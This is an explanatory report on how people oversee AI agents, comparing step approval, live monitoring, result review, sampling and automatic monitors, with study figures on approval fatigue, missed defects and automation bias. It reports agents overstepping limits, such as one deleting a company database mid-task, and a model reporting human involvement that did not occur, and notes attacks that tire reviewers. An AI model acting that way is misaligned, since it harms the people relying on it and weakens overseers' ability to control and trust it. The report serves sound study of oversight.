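Agents often carry on when they should stop, so companies rely on people to catch their mistakes. People notice obvious failures, but they miss many errors in work that looks finished, and they approve most dangerous actions when the requests are mixed in with dozens of harmless ones. They do better when they have fewer cases to review, more time, and the skill to do the job themselves.

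| Form | What the person sees | Time to decide | What they can still change | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | One proposed action | Seconds, while the agent waits | That action | Approving becomes a habit |
| Watch and take over | The work as it happens | Until the agent's next action | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet | The person notices too late |
| Review the result | The finished work | Minutes or hours, if no queue builds up | Anything that hasn't taken effect | Plausible work passes |
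| Check a sample | A few finished cases | As long as they like | Mostly how the agent handles later cases | Rare errors fall outside the sample |
| Let the agent close the cases it is sure of | Only the doubtful cases | More per case, since there are fewer | Nothing in the closed cases | Confident mistakes reach nobody |

### Approving every step

Requiring approval may be less safe than it seems, even though nothing happens until a person agrees. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

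A high approval rate doesn't prove that human reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI reports that an automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions that its coding agent, Codex, asks to take outside its restricted workspace. Testing whether human reviewers are paying attention requires planting bad requests among the real ones.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

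The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had just started.

Many users reduce how often agents ask them for permission. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new ones. Oversight also decreases as tasks get harder. Among agents that Anthropic's customers run, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude estimated these two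 percentages, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a human reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many requests can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

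People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some of those users probably want a different approach and haven't found a mistake. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent.

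*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight centred on a plan, but people weren't much better at correcting the ones that did occur. A plan also covers only what the agent expects to do. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task when it deleted the company's database, so its plan would probably not have mentioned the deletion.

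### Watching and taking over

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results appear faster than people can review them. Long runs are also hard to watch. Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but by January 2026 its longest runs, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes. Few people can stay alert that long when almost nothing goes wrong. When something does go wrong, it may happen too quickly for them to intervene, since PocketOS's deletion took nine seconds.

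People interrupt Claude for good reasons. About a third of the interruptions Anthropic examined gave it missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But we can't tell from these logs how many mistakes users missed.

Timing also matters. Alibaba's workers did worst when they took over after the customer had become frustrated. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. People overseeing an agent therefore need something to point out those moments, and whatever does so has to be able to recognise them.

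### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers have more time and can reject anything that hasn't taken effect, but it is hard for them to know when to look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

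Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they readily saw that something was wrong when a check failed visibly.

Tasks in which people caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Skill also seemed to matter, as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

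A reminder that the agent can fail may help people catch mistakes for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers from 18 people. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Feedback or practice could explain the increase.

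A better display doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their accuracy. Some agent work also gets no human review. Review became less common at the company that doubled its output, and Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44% of 230 agent-written changes merged into established open-source projects in May and June 2026.

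### Checking a sample and closing the confident cases

Checking a sample of cases usually comes too late to prevent mistakes, but it measures how often the agent is wrong. Samples often miss rare errors. If an agent mishandles one case in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors. The checkers also have to judge each case before seeing the agent's verdict, as with Elastic's alerts.

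Letting the agent close the cases it is sure of saves the most time, because nobody reviews them. How well this works depends on how well the agent recognises its doubtful cases, and on hard programming tasks that ability was close to chance. A company that uses this form also needs to check a sample of the closed cases, or it will never learn about the mistakes the agent was sure about.

### When a review pays

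A review is worth doing if the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the reviewer's time

In the phishing example, the agent passes 880 of 1,000 reported emails as harmless, and 24 of those are threats, an error rate of 2.7%. If reading an email takes a minute and an analyst costs £30 an hour, each review costs 50p. In Bono's experiment, analysts caught 83% of the agent's planted misses when they couldn't see its verdict and 54% when they could.

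| Average cost of a missed threat | Loss prevented per email, verdict hidden | Loss prevented per email, verdict shown | Is it worth 50p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 23p | 15p | No |
| £30 | 68p | 44p | Only with the verdict hidden |
| £1,000 | £22.64 | £14.73 | Yes, either way |

The review is worth its cost if a missed threat costs the company, on average, more than about £22 when the verdict is hidden or £34 when it is shown. The average cost of a missed phishing email is hard to estimate, because most do no harm but a few let an attacker into the whole company.

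This rule leaves out the harm reviewers do by overturning correct verdicts. Analysts who couldn't see the agent's verdict wrongly marked 35% of harmless emails as malicious, and those who could see it disagreed with 14% of its correct "harmless" verdicts. On the 856 harmless emails, that makes about 300 false alarms with the verdict hidden and 120 with it shown. If each false alarm costs £5 to sort out, human review is worth the money only when a missed threat costs more than about £80. Showing the verdict is better between £80 and about £130, and hiding it is better above that. A company that fears a serious breach would therefore hide the verdict, while one that mostly gets clumsy scams might reasonably let the agent close the emails without review.

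### Whether people improve on the AI

The difference between 83% and 54% is one example of automation bias, which researchers have found in many other settings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists were less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. People corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, and so did those who liked AI. Interfaces that make agreeing easier than disagreeing, such as Elastic's one-click button, could therefore let more errors through. Recruiters who saw biased recommendations also shifted towards them.

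A broader test is whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the result depended on which was stronger. Working together beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, but fell 0.54 short when the AI was.

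Most of those experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall gain or loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that updates itself as new studies appear, finds a loss again. Across 1,955 results, people working with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margin of error on that loss (0.18 to 0.52) includes the older estimate of 0.23, so the loss hasn't clearly grown.

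Results vary a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with suggestions from a standard formula and a language model. They outperformed the better of a person or a language model using the formula alone by about 10%. Comparing against the better of the two is a demanding test, because a company often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better at a task.

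### The case for removing the person from some decisions

The best argument for removing human reviewers is that an automatic check can do their job much better. Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces step-by-step approval with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

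This means the person adds very little. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person spends ten seconds considering each command, which costs about 8p. Without the automatic check, a person who caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate would be worth paying for if each dangerous command did more than about £600 of damage. With the check in place, the damage would have to exceed roughly £15,000.

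The design avoids one source of automation bias because the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision to approve an action. Bono's analysts, by contrast, could read a plausible reason for each wrong verdict.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive.

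Planted commands may be easier to recognise than real mistakes. In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves.

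The evidence supports letting agents make frequent, small, reversible decisions without human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared irreversible, so a person could concentrate on those. Anthropic also argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because experienced users move towards monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Such a rule would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for each kind of consequential action, such as transferring money, deleting data or messaging outsiders.

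### The case for keeping one

Accountability is one reason to keep a person involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A developer clicking through the fiftieth request of the day hardly meets this condition. Accountability therefore supports giving a named person the time and authority to refuse, rather than requiring more approvals. Experiments can't settle this legal and ethical argument, but they can show whether a safeguard works. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but knowing the agent's error rate didn't protect the analysts in Bono's study from it.

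People may also handle rare cases better, because they can know things that the agent's records don't contain. The gain of 0.46 where people were stronger than the AI supports this, as do the security analysts who knew which colleagues had reason to run a hacking tool. But rare errors are the ones that tired reviewers miss, so this advantage helps only if something brings the unusual case to a person's attention, as a failed check did for Dissanayake's participants.

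The last reason is that skills fade without practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee agents. They cite studies of other automated systems, some early research on generative AI, and developers who feel distant from the code they have to review. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how quickly overseers of agents lose their skills. The evidence that skill matters is firmer, since advanced programmers caught over three times as many hidden defects as beginners.

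People who only approve an agent's work get little practice doing that work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and setting up ways to preserve their skills. A company could do some of this by having staff handle a random share of cases from the start, without seeing the agent's verdict. These cases would also show how often the agent was wrong, but a security centre would have to accept more false alarms.
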